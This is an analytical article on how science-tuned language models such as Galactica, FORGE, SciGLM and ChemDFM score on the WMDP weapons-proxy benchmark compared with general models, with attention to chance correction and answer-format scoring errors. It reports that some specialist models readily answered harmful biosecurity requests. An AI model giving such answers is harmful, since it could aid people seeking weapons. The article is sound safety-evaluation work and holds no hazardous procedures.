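# How chemistry- and biology-tuned language models score on tests of hazardous knowledge

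## The models, the tests and the claim

Large language models learn to predict text, and the best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learn from text on almost every subject. Research groups have also built a smaller set of language models for chemistry, biomedicine and science in general, mostly to answer technical questions, summarize papers and predict how molecules behave. Domain tuning is training that concentrates a language model on one field, and it produces a specialist model. A frontier generalist is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the date of a comparison.

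Much scientific knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate research but could also help people make weapons, so specialist models matter in debates about AI policy. Developers of frontier generalists usually keep the parameters on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and watch for abuse. Most specialists are open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. If a modest amount of training on chemistry or biology papers gave a small, downloadable model as much hazardous knowledge as the largest generalists have, controls on those generalists would miss much of the danger. Testing whether domain tuning has that effect requires measurement, and the answer depends on how developers make specialists and what the tests can detect.

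### Three routes to a specialist

A language model's size is the number of its parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Its training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers begin with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The most direct way to build a specialist model is to pretrain it on scientific text.

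In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) at Meta AI trained five models, ranging from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, on a corpus of 106 billion tokens. They hoped that a small, curated corpus could replace a large, uncurated one. About 88 billion of the tokens came from 48 million papers, and only about 1 billion came from the general web. They went through the corpus a little over four times, for 450 billion training tokens in all. The corpus also included protein sequences, DNA and molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a string of characters. The developers added about 780,000 ready-made prompts on chemical properties.

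Yin, Dash and colleagues (2023) took the same approach in *FORGE* at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, using 257 billion tokens from over 200 million scientific articles. Their abstract describes models of up to 26 billion parameters, but the largest in the model list they published with the weights has 22.4 billion. The list also includes much smaller models for single fields, including one for chemistry and one for biology with 1.44 billion parameters each.

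*From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a survey of chemistry language models, calls pretraining from scratch "cost-prohibitive" and recommends continued pretraining, in which the developer takes a finished general model, the base model, and resumes next-token prediction on domain text. In *BioMistral* (2024), Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues started from Mistral 7B Instruct, an open-weight general model, and continued its training on 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers. They chose that amount so that one and a half passes would fit a 20-hour limit on a French public supercomputer. They also merged the resulting model with its base by interpolating between their parameters, which requires no further training. One such merge, BioMistral-7B-SLERP, also appears in safety tests.

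Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Developing ChemDFM as a Large Language Foundation Model for Chemistry*, took continued pretraining further by training LLaMA-13B, a general model from Meta, on 34 billion tokens from 3.9 million chemistry papers and 49 million tokens from textbooks. They then trained it on 2.7 million worked instructions, many of them exercises in reading and writing SMILES. At both stages they mixed in general text so that the model would keep its command of ordinary language. In the second stage, general examples outnumbered chemical ones by about two to one.

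Developers can also specialise a model through that second stage, instruction tuning, alone. The model trains on questions paired with answers instead of running text. In *ChemLLM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used templates to turn database records into 7 million questions and answers, because most chemical information sits in structured databases, which are poorly suited to training a conversational model. They started with InternLM2-Base-7B and first tuned it on 1.7 million general pairs. SciGLM was tuned more lightly. *SciInstruct* (2024) describes its training set of 254,051 instructions in physics, chemistry, mathematics and formal proof, which the developers produced with a language model that criticised and revised its own solutions. The set does not cover biology, so a biology score for SciGLM mostly reflects its base model and general practice in scientific reasoning rather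 than biological tuning.

| Model | Route | Parameters | Domain training data | Base model | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Pretraining from scratch | 125 million to 120 billion | 106 billion tokens, mostly papers | None | 2022 |
| FORGE | Pretraining from scratch | Up to 22–26 billion | 257 billion tokens of scientific articles | None | 2023 |
| BioMistral | Continued pretraining | 7 billion | 3 billion tokens of biomedical papers | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 2024 |
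| ChemDFM | Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning | 13 billion | 34 billion tokens of chemistry; 2.7 million instructions | LLaMA-13B | 2024 |
| ChemLLM | Instruction tuning | 7 billion | 7 million chemistry question-answer pairs | InternLM2-Base-7B | 2024 |
| SciGLM | Instruction tuning | 6 billion | 254,051 science and mathematics instructions | ChatGLM3 series | 2024 |

Training on papers can give a base model facts it may not have seen before. According to *SciInstruct*, worked problems instead help a model make better use of what it memorised in pretraining. This gives some reason to expect continued pretraining on papers to add more new hazardous knowledge than training on a quarter of a million exercises. The distinction is not clean, however, because ChemLLM's 7 million pairs also contain many facts about molecules.

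Galactica's largest version, unlike the other specialized models here, is not small. It has 120 billion parameters, which makes it comparable in size to OPT (175 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion), the open general models with which Taylor and colleagues compared it. A 7-billion-parameter specialist might trail a frontier generalist only because it is smaller. Size is a much weaker explanation for any shortfall in Galactica's scores, so they are better evidence of how specialization itself affects performance.

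These comparisons do not completely isolate the effect of specialization. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025), an Oak Ridge comparison of scientific and general models, sets Galactica beside Llama 4 Scout, a general model from Meta with 109 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token. The two models have similar total parameter counts, but the paper reports that Llama 4 Scout was trained on roughly 40 trillion tokens, about ninety times what Galactica processed. Scientific papers would need to make up only about 0.2 per cent of that text to match the 88 billion tokens of papers in Galactica's corpus. The total does not show how much science Llama 4 Scout was trained on, but it does show that a specialist model, despite its higher proportion of scientific text, was not necessarily trained on more of it than a general model.

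### The construction of WMDP

The most common test of hazardous knowledge in these comparisons is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) built it with a consortium of academics and technical consultants, at a cost of more than $200,000. They wanted a public test because the existing ones were private to individual laboratories. They also wanted a target for unlearning, the attempt to remove selected knowledge from a trained model.

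The work began with threat models, which describe the stages a malicious actor would have to pass through. The biological threat model covers the idea for an attack, a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and finally release, and it concentrates on transmissible agents that could cause a pandemic. The chemical threat model covers procurement, synthesis, purification, transport and deployment. Specialists in each field then wrote multiple-choice questions, with four options each, that someone might face at those stages. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

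A public test of weapons-making knowledge would itself be hazardous, and much of the design is meant to avoid that. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into bands, from general science to directly dangerous information, and took their questions from the band in between, which covers knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it or a component of it. The team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as potentially sensitive. Two further experts examined each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers then helped check the whole set against United States export-control rules.

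WMDP is thus a proxy, and its value depends on how well its public questions represent the more sensitive knowledge the team left out. To check this, Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, a small general model, on the public biology questions and on 122 private ones that they had removed as too sensitive. Its private and public scores were about the same as each other, both before and after they applied their unlearning method. This is encouraging, but it concerns one model of 7 billion parameters in one subject. Tuning a model for chemistry could in principle change its public score without changing its private one, or the reverse.

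The current version of WMDP has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and the rest on cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, gave the total as 4,157. Some early results are based on that longer list, so small differences between scores from the two releases deserve little weight.

Li and colleagues tested models zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt. The model's answer was whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. A model cannot refuse under this method, so the score reflects knowledge rather than willingness to help. This matters when comparing a model that has had extensive safety training with one that has had almost none. The model also cannot reason before answering, so the score may understate the ability of models that do well by working through a problem.

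On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the answers right. Raw accuracy therefore flatters weak models, and a correction is simple to derive. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the others. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4,

and solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

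Random guessing yields 0 and answering every question correctly yields 1. An accuracy of 40 per cent becomes 0.20, and an accuracy of 85 per cent becomes 0.80. Raw accuracy makes the weaker of those two models appear to have nearly half the knowledge of the stronger, but the corrected score puts it at a quarter. Models can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, so k is only a rough measure of the share of answers known. It is still a better common scale than raw accuracy. A score below zero is possible and usually means bad luck or a problem with the answer format.

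The number of questions limits the precision of any score. For a model that gets half of the chemistry questions right, sampling error gives a 95 per cent interval of about 5 percentage points either way, or 0.065 on the corrected scale. Biology has three times as many questions, so the interval is a little under 3 points either way. If a chemistry specialist beats a rival by 2 points on WMDP, that is weak evidence that it is better.

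### Two forms of the claim

The claim that domain tuning makes small models dangerous has a strong and a weak version, and people seldom say which they mean. The strong version is that tuning gives a smaller model as much hazardous capability as frontier models have, while the weak version is only that it gives the model more than its base model has.

The distance between the two is easy to express. Take the scores of a base model, of the specialist that developers tuned from it, and of a frontier generalist of the same date, all on the same hazard test, where the base starts below the frontier. The share of the gap that tuning closes is

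(specialist − base) / (frontier − base).

The weak form holds if the value is above 0, and the strong form holds if it is 1 or more. If the base scores 0.40, the specialist 0.45 and the frontier model 0.80, tuning has closed an eighth of the gap, so the weak form holds but the strong form does not. Galactica and FORGE have no base model, so their scores can be used to test only the strong form.

The difference matters for policy because it affects marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of the models and sources already available. A specialist model may score well above its base model and still add almost no risk if a better general model is free to download, because someone looking for hazardous knowledge would have no reason to choose the specialist. The strong form, if true, would be far more troubling, since the small model would offer frontier-level help without the frontier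 developer's controls.

Researchers have published claims very close to the strong form about ordinary chemistry. Zhang and colleagues describe ChemLLM's results on core chemical tasks as "comparable to GPT-4". Zhao and colleagues report that ChemDFM outperforms GPT-4 on a large share of chemical tasks despite being much smaller. They argue that general training text sacrifices depth for breadth and that chemical knowledge is "largely missing" from it. If that is true of chemistry as a whole, one would expect it to be true of the hazardous parts too, and a small model trained on the right text could then outperform a large one that wasn't.

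Both comparisons used mostly exercises on molecules and reactions, and neither team tested weapons-related knowledge. A model that names compounds correctly may not know what a weapons programme requires, so any claim about danger needs separate evidence.

Much of the writing on safety takes that step without examining it. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields and measured how often models answered in violation of a safety policy. They included six specialist models and introduced the result with the words "Despite their superior domain competence". Their main results for those six models consist entirely of policy violation rates, which measure how often a model went along with a request, not whether the chemistry or biology in its replies was right.

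Labrak and colleagues directly measured the competence of one of the six models, and their result does not support the phrase. BioMistral-7B-SLERP averaged 55.4 per cent on their ten medical question sets, against 66.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general model that was already behind the frontier. Jiang and colleagues may have meant only that specialist models know more than general models of similar size, which is closer to the weak form and easier to defend. But the phrase does not include that qualification, and a reader could easily take it in the strong form.

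Weak-form statements are common and usually more careful. *SciDFM* (2024), a paper on a competing science model, describes SciGLM as an improvement on its base model, ChatGLM, in complex scientific and mathematical problems, with no loss in general language understanding. The comparison covers ordinary science and doesn't include frontier models.

Herron and colleagues dispute the strong form of the claim. They compared four specialists (SciGLM, Galactica, FORGE and a materials-science model, Darwin 1.5) with Llama 4 Scout, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini. They report that the specialists did worse on scientific knowledge, reasoning and safety, "despite being specifically trained on scientific content". They suggest this is because specialists lack the robust reasoning and the alignment techniques that general-purpose models acquire in development. They remain concerned about safety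 because they also found the specialists prone to harmful output in fields such as biosecurity. These findings are compatible, since a model that knows less may also refuse fewer harmful requests.

Their comparison shows that those specialists did worse than those generalists, but it cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from specializing. The general models date from 2025 and Galactica from 2022, so differences in age, training text and later refinement coincide with the difference in specialization.

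The disagreement stems from different views of what holds a model back on scientific problems. Zhao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a lack of domain knowledge, while Herron and colleagues attribute much of it to weak reasoning. If missing facts are the main obstacle, training a small model on a few billion tokens of the right papers could improve it greatly, but if the obstacle is reasoning, most of the gap will remain. Taylor and colleagues' mathematics results give some support to each side. A Galactica model of 30 billion parameters beat PaLM, a general Google model eighteen times its size, on a set of competition problems. But Minerva, which is PaLM after further training on mathematical text, scored 33.6 per cent, compared with 20.4 for the largest Galactica. A small specialized model can therefore beat a larger general one, but it may lose that advantage once the larger model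 is specialized too.

WMDP should favour the strong form of the claim, because it asks for one fact at a time and requires no plan. However, Li and colleagues say that a low-skilled person could find much of what its biology questions cover through routine online searches, and general models train on that sort of public text. They also caution that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not make it unsafe, because it may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A specialist model that matched frontier models on WMDP would therefore have passed only the easiest part of the test for the strong form. One that fell well short in a fair trial would be hard to describe as a frontier-level danger.

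## Scores on the weapons-proxy quiz

If domain tuning brought smaller models level with frontier models, their WMDP scores should be similar. Herron and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running all 3,668 questions on four specialist models and three general ones. Other developers have since run the biology and chemistry questions on general models of many sizes and on models specialized for programming, and their results help explain the gap that Herron and colleagues found.

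### The Oak Ridge comparison

The specialists were Galactica-120B, SciGLM-6B, a 25.6-billion-parameter instruction-following version of FORGE, and Darwin 1.5. Darwin 1.5 is a 7-billion-parameter model for materials science and chemistry. Its developers started from LLaMA-7B and trained it on data that included 6 million materials-science papers, about 333,000 question-answer pairs and 22 tasks in predicting the properties of materials. The generalists were Llama 4 Scout, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI sold o4-mini as a small, cheap reasoning model, so the comparison leaves out the strongest system available at the time.

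Herron and colleagues tested the models zero-shot and with two worked examples in the prompt. They ran each experiment four times and averaged the results, but ran Claude and o4-mini only once because of the cost. They report only zero-shot scores for those two models. The table below adds the chance-corrected score for each subject, calculated from the better of a model's two settings.

| Model | Biology, zero-shot | Biology, two examples | Chemistry, zero-shot | Chemistry, two examples | Biology, corrected | Chemistry, corrected |
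|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.35% | – | 72.06% | – | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.74% | – | 69.36% | – | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 65.67% | 81.57% | 49.75% | 65.72% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Galactica-120B | 62.80% | 62.95% | 44.93% | 40.75% | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| SciGLM-6B | 47.90% | 61.41% | 38.73% | 43.41% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Darwin 1.5 | 37.45% | 42.54% | 15.99% | 27.04% | 0.23 | 0.03 |
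| FORGE | 11.65% | 26.91% | 13.08% | 24.16% | 0.03 | −0.01 |

All the specialists score well below o4-mini and Claude. After correction for guessing, Galactica's best chemistry accuracy of 44.93 per cent becomes (0.4493 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.27, and o4-mini's 72.06 per cent becomes 0.63. Galactica therefore reaches 42 per cent of o4-mini's corrected score, compared with 62 per cent of its raw accuracy. The gap is smaller in biology, where Galactica reaches about 61 per cent of o4-mini's corrected score.

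The 27-point difference is too large for sampling error to explain. With 408 chemistry questions, the standard error of the difference between two such models is a little over 3 percentage points. Repeating the o4-mini run three more times would probably have moved its score by a point or two.

Herron and colleagues rank Galactica third on WMDP, behind o4-mini and Claude, and conclude that all three hold substantial knowledge open to misuse. But in their table, Llama 4 Scout beats Galactica in every column, including the two for cybersecurity, the benchmark's remaining subject. Scout's lead without examples in the prompt is about 3 points in biology and 5 in chemistry, which is small enough to be chance, but it grows to 19 and 25 points with two examples. The ranking wrongly puts a specialist above a generalist of similar total size, so someone who read only the text could take it as support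 for the strong form of the claim.

The cybersecurity results also show that Galactica's training text gave it subject-specific knowledge. Its best cybersecurity score is 32.53 per cent, or 0.10 after correction, compared with 0.51 in biology. Llama 4 Scout, with examples, reaches 0.50 in cybersecurity and 0.75 in biology. The comparison is loose because the subjects differ in difficulty, but Galactica's knowledge is far more uneven than Llama 4 Scout's, as would be expected from a corpus made up mostly of papers. A scientific corpus can evidently give a model some of the knowledge that WMDP tests, though it gave Galactica much less than Llama 4 Scout got from general training.

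SciGLM's results are harder to explain by training on domain text. With two examples it scored 61.41 per cent in biology and 43.41 in chemistry, statistically indistinguishable from Galactica's scores in both subjects. It has a twentieth of Galactica's parameters, and its tuning data contained no biology. The general training of its base model, ChatGLM3, apparently raised its WMDP biology score as much as 48 million scientific papers raised Galactica's.

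### Scores below chance

FORGE's zero-shot scores are too low to be a measure of knowledge. A model that guessed at random on 408 four-option questions would average 25 per cent, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 408) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. FORGE scored 13.08 per cent, which is 5.6 standard errors below guessing. In biology, where there are more questions, its 11.65 per cent is 11 standard errors below. Pure ignorance does not produce results like these. Nor does a habit of always choosing the same letter, unless that letter is right unusually seldom.

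A model could score below 25%, the average for random guessing among four options, for a few reasons. It could recognise the right answers and avoid them, which would require the knowledge it seems, from its score, to lack. It could refuse to answer questions that look dangerous. Or the scoring program could mark its replies wrong because they don't contain an answer in the required format.

FORGE's results on harmless questions point strongly to the last of these. In zero-shot tests, it scored 14.89 per cent on SciQ and 12.91 per cent on ARC-Challenge, two sets of ordinary science questions that a model has no safety reason to refuse. When the prompt included two examples showing what an answer should look like, its scores on both sets rose to about 26 per cent, and its WMDP scores also rose to chance.

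A model's reported accuracy is the share of its replies from which the program can extract a letter, multiplied by the accuracy on those replies. If FORGE's readable answers were no better than chance, 25 per cent of them would be correct, and its reported accuracy of 13.08 per cent in chemistry would imply that only about 52 per cent of its replies were readable. If its readable answers were better than chance, the readable share was even lower.

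Herron and colleagues interpret the low scores of FORGE and Darwin as a sign of "reduced potential for misuse". The scores don't support this, because a scoring program's failure to find a letter doesn't show what a person could learn from reading the reply. FORGE also readily answered harmful requests elsewhere in the same study, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Two of the paper's three authors helped build FORGE, so unfamiliarity with the model is unlikely to explain their view.

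Even the chance-level scores FORGE got when given examples may understate what it knows. The Oak Ridge team also gave the models roughly 500 open-ended questions in each of four ordinary sciences, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the answers from 0 to 1. FORGE did best of the four specialists, with 0.49 in chemistry and 0.48 in biology, so a model can write passable answers on a subject even when it fails a multiple-choice test almost completely. Galactica, the best specialist on WMDP, averaged 0.30 in both subjects, the lowest of any model.

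Those open-ended results still do not support the strong form of the claim. In chemistry, the generalists all averaged above FORGE, with o4-mini at 0.95, Claude at 0.78 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.64. GPT-4o also generated the questions and reference answers, which could favour a model from the same company. That might help to explain o4-mini's lead over Claude, but it poorly explains why Claude and Llama 4 Scout also beat every specialist.

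Darwin, a materials-science model, shows a milder version of FORGE's pattern. Its chemistry score of 15.99 per cent is about four standard errors below chance, and examples raise it only to 27.04 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance. In biology, which it was not tuned for, it scored 42.54 per cent. Every model in the table did better on the biology questions, and Darwin's answers may have been hard to parse in both subjects, so the gap is not good evidence that it knows more about biology than chemistry.

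General-purpose models can also lose points because of answer format. Llama 4 Scout scored 31.36 per cent on SciQ without examples and 96.73 per cent with two. Two examples are too few to teach basic science, so most of the gain must come from showing the model the format. If the examples did nothing else, Llama 4 Scout gave readable answers to only about a third of the SciQ questions without them. Its WMDP scores without examples are therefore likely to be too low, and its scores with examples are fairer to compare with Galactica's.

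There is less evidence that bad formatting also hides what Galactica knows. Galactica answered 85.41 per cent of SciQ questions correctly with no examples, so most of its replies were readable. Adding examples raised the biology scores of the other four models that received them by between 5 and 16 points, but raised Galactica's by less than a fifth of a point. Its chemistry score fell by 4 points. This evidence is not conclusive, because examples could improve a specialist model's formatting while also making its answers less accurate. According to *ChemEval* (2024), a benchmark of chemistry tasks, chemistry models follow instructions significantly less well than general ones, and few-shot prompts lowered the performance of ChemDFM, ChemLLM and LlaSMol, another chemistry-tuned model.

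When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, they avoided the parsing problem by scoring the probability that a model gives to each answer letter. Every question then gets an answer, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score close to 25 per cent. FORGE scored half that, which is good evidence that the Oak Ridge scorer was extracting letters from generated text.

Developers of newer models have found and corrected the same problem. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two models that sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, including Llama 4 Maverick, a larger relative of Llama 4 Scout. Meta used a separate language model to extract the intended answers. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) traces the problem to a dollar sign before the answer placeholder in the standard prompt for three biology tests. Some models copied the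 sign into their replies, and the scoring program counted clear answers as missing until Reflection removed the dollar sign. Without such corrections, a specialist model could score well below its actual knowledge and so seem much safer than it is.

### General and coding models on the same questions

The Oak Ridge study includes only three general models, none of them small. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment of 18 models, reports scores for small general models on the biology and chemistry sections of WMDP. The smallest, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 73.5 per cent in biology and 53.7 per cent in chemistry. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.6 and 53.2. Both open-weight models, which have no special training in chemistry or biology, did clearly better than Galactica, which has about 15 times as many parameters.

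The two laboratories used different set-ups, so comparisons between their scores need checking. Shanghai AI Lab ran each question once and let models write out their answers, with a limit of 4,096 tokens for models without a reasoning mode and no limit for the others. Two models appear in both studies in the same or a similar form. o4-mini scored 87.7 per cent in biology and 71.8 in chemistry in Shanghai, against 87.35 and 72.06 at Oak Ridge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better in Shanghai, with 86.3 and 72.3 per cent when it answered directly and 87.1 and 75.3 when it reasoned first. The difference in set-up therefore seems to change scores by a few points for a model that handles the answer format well. Qwen-2.5-7B's leads over Galactica, of about 11 points in biology and 9 in chemistry, are larger than that.

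The Oak Ridge figures seem less trustworthy on other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, Oak Ridge put Darwin at 54.26 per cent and Claude at 41.41 per cent zero-shot. Darwin's score then dropped to 12.63 per cent with two examples, and Shanghai AI Lab measured Claude at 67.7 per cent on the same set without reasoning. At least one of the Oak Ridge numbers appears to be wrong, and the close match for o4-mini on WMDP mainly supports the o4-mini figure.

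The Shanghai report also gives human scores from Dev and colleagues (2025). Experts working without outside resources averaged 60.5 per cent in biology and 43.3 in chemistry. Every model in the Shanghai study beat them, which Shanghai AI Lab interprets as a sign that hazardous knowledge is widely accessible. Galactica, a 2022 model, also beats both averages by a couple of points. But the baseline is weak because it rests on two experts in each subject, and a specialist in one area of chemistry may know little about another. The lab also cautions that GPT-4 answered 60 to 75 per cent of WMDP correctly, while studies of several models found that they gave people no significant help beyond the internet.

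Meta built its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM) to write and reason about computer code. Before release, Meta tested it with several system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, to find the best performance. CWM scored 78.1 per cent in biology and 64.6 per cent in chemistry, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of ±2.3 and ±4.5 points. Its score on weapons-related chemistry was about 20 points higher than that of any of the four models specialized for science. Qwen3-Coder, a much larger coding model from Alibaba, scored 83.2 per cent in biology and 65.9 per cent in chemistry.

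Reflection has published scores for more recent models, but only for open-weight ones and only in chemistry. It used probability scoring, which avoids unreadable answers but gives models no chance to reason before choosing a letter. Most of the newer models need to reason to do their best. Scores ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 per cent. GLM-5.3 scored highest, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were within about a point of it, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 62.4 per cent.

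The next table lists some of these results by chemistry score. For Galactica and SciGLM, it shows the better of the two Oak Ridge settings in each subject.

| Model or group | Kind | Parameters | Biology | Chemistry | Chemistry, corrected | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts per subject | Human | – | 60.5% | 43.3% | 0.24 | Reported by Shanghai AI Lab |
| SciGLM-6B | Science specialist | 6 billion | 61.4% | 43.4% | 0.25 | Herron and colleagues |
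| Galactica-120B | Science specialist | 120 billion | 63.0% | 44.9% | 0.27 | Herron and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 8 billion | 71.6% | 53.2% | 0.38 | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | General | 7 billion | 73.5% | 53.7% | 0.38 | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Qwen-3-8B, reasoning | General | 8 billion | 78.6% | 61.8% | 0.49 | Shanghai AI Lab |
| Beam | General, with a focus on code and reasoning | 501 billion, 23 billion active | – | 62.4% | 0.50 | Reflection |
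| CWM | Coding specialist | 32 billion | 78.1% | 64.6% | 0.53 | Meta |
| Llama-3.1-405B | General | 405 billion | 85.1% | 69.4% | 0.59 | Shanghai AI Lab |
| o4-mini | General | Undisclosed | 87.7% | 71.8% | 0.62 | Shanghai AI Lab |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 120 billion | 86.3% | 73.3% | 0.64 | Meta |
| GLM-5.3 | General | – | – | 78.2% | 0.71 | Reflection |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | Undisclosed | 85.2% | 79.4% | 0.73 | Shanghai AI Lab |

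Differences of a few points between rows mean little, especially between testers, but every general and coding model here outscored the science specialists by larger margins, which start at about 8 points in chemistry. The highest score from Reflection's newer models is no better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's in 2025. This may be because the newer models lacked room to reason, or because leaked and faulty questions distorted the top of the scale. A closed frontier model of 2026, tested with full reasoning, could well score higher than any system in the table.

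The bottom of the table matters more than the top for assessing marginal risk. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are free to download and small enough to run on modest hardware. Either would be a better offline source of the facts WMDP covers than Galactica, which is far more demanding to run. On this test, at least, the older science models add nothing to what was already available by 2025.

### Age, size and specialization

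These scores rule out the strong form of the claim for the four specialist models that Herron and colleagues tested, though FORGE and Darwin may not have been tested fairly. It is harder to say how much of the shortfall comes from specialization and how much from the models' age and size.

The Shanghai results include models of different sizes from the same family, so they allow a rough estimate of how much size affects scores. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 scored about 8 points higher in biology and 11 higher in chemistry than the 7-billion version. Llama 3.1 gained 13.5 and 16 points between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. SciGLM's best scores are 26 and 29 points behind o4-mini's at Oak Ridge. If a fiftyfold increase in size raised SciGLM's scores as much as it raised Llama's, it would close a little over half of the gap, so size is a substantial part of the explanation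 for SciGLM's lower scores.

Model size can hardly explain Galactica's result, because Galactica had more parameters than most of the models that beat it, some of which were a fifteenth of its size.

Age is a more plausible explanation, but it combines several causes. A general model from 2024 or 2025 has usually been trained on far more text than one from 2022, and its developers have had more time to learn how to select that text and train a model to answer questions. Galactica's training run was far smaller than Llama 4 Scout's. Later progress at a fixed model size has been slower. Qwen-3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 3.5 points higher than Qwen-2.5-7B in biology and 1 point higher in chemistry. That comparison covers only one step from an already strong starting point, so it doesn't show how much models gained between 2022 and 2024.

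A fairer test of whether specialization helped Galactica would compare it with a general model of the same period and similar size, such as OPT or BLOOM. Taylor and colleagues compared Galactica with both, but the Oak Ridge study includes neither. Galactica might well beat both on WMDP, and its scientific corpus would then explain the difference. It would still score far below a small general model from 2024, which is the comparison that matters for assessing danger.

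Reasoning is another possible explanation. Herron and colleagues found that the specialists trailed further in logical reasoning than in scientific knowledge, although they credit the generalists' overall lead to extensive pretraining data, alignment techniques and safety measures. The Shanghai study tested three models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gives some idea of how much it contributes on WMDP:

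| Model | Biology gain from reasoning | Chemistry gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.6 points | 7.1 points |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.8 points | 3.0 points |

Galactica trails o4-mini by about 24 points in biology and 27 in chemistry. On these figures, reasoning before answering could account for perhaps a quarter of the chemistry gap and very little of the biology gap. The comparison is imperfect, since training a model to reason may also improve the answers it gives without reasoning first. But most of what WMDP measures seems to be stored knowledge, and the specialist models have less of it. This is some evidence against Zhao and colleagues' argument that general training text largely lacks chemical knowledge. General models appear to absorb much of the public science that WMDP covers because they are trained on so much text.

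Specialist training may still make a difference, as the scores of CWM, a coding model, suggest. CWM was about 8 points behind gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in biology and 9 behind in chemistry. On the cybersecurity questions, which are closest to its speciality, CWM scored 63.6 per cent to gpt-oss-120b's 61.4, a difference within the margin of error. Training on code may have helped CWM catch up there, but CWM still trailed Llama 4 Maverick, the best general model in Meta's comparison, which scored 70.5.

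If chemistry tuning works in the same way, a chemistry specialist should do somewhat better on hazardous chemistry than a general model of similar overall ability, but worse than much stronger general models. The Oak Ridge study cannot confirm this. It leaves out ChemDFM, ChemLLM and BioMistral, which had much more training in chemistry or biomedicine than SciGLM, and it includes no specialist tuned from a strong recent base model. A developer who continued training Qwen-3-32B on chemistry papers would start from 67.2 per cent in chemistry, 22 points above Galactica's best score, and even a small gain would make the model more capable than any specialist in the comparison.

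SciGLM's comparison with Qwen-2.5-7B is the closest to a fair one between a tuned model and a generalist of the same size. SciGLM scores 12 points lower in biology and 10 points lower in chemistry. ChatGLM3, the model SciGLM was tuned from, may already have been weaker than Qwen-2.5-7B, or tuning may have removed some of its knowledge. Tuning may even have raised its scores from a lower starting point. Only testing ChatGLM3 on the same questions with the same prompts could distinguish these possibilities.

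## What tuning adds to the same base model

SciGLM's distance from Qwen-2.5-7B or o4-mini cannot show whether tuning helped it, because that distance combines two quantities. For any specialist with a base model,

specialist − frontier = (specialist − base) − (frontier − base).

The first bracket is the change that tuning made. The second is the gap between the base model and the other general model before tuning, which depends on the size, age and training of both. Comparing a 2022 or 2023 specialist with a 2025 generalist, as Herron and colleagues did, gives only the left-hand side.

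Measuring what tuning adds requires testing the base model and a tuned model of the same architecture and size on the same questions. The prompts must also work equally well for both, because if a developer adjusts them to suit the tuned model, the resulting gain in its score could be mistaken for added knowledge.

Even in a matched pair, a higher score has more than one possible cause. The domain text may contain facts that were not in the base model's training data, and the claim about danger depends on this. If the base model was already trained on much of the same literature, there are fewer new facts to learn. Tuning may also just make the model familiar with a kind of test, which adds nothing a person could use elsewhere. Tuning can make the model worse at following instructions or at subjects outside the new field, because it adjusts the same parameters that hold the model's earlier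 skills. Researchers call this forgetting, and ChemDFM's developers included general text in the hope of limiting it.

### Medical models and their bases

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the general models they came from. Medicine is related to the biology in WMDP but is not the same subject. However, the study has the controls that most comparisons of specialist models lack.

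Jeong and colleagues used two kinds of test. The first covered medical knowledge, with 13 sets of questions drawn from licensing and academic exams, research abstracts and nine subjects of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Those subjects include virology and medical genetics. The second, with eight sets, required models to interpret real clinical notes, which look very different from the journal articles most of the specialist models had trained on. Jeong and colleagues left three of the ten models out of the knowledge comparison because their developers had already trained them on those exams.

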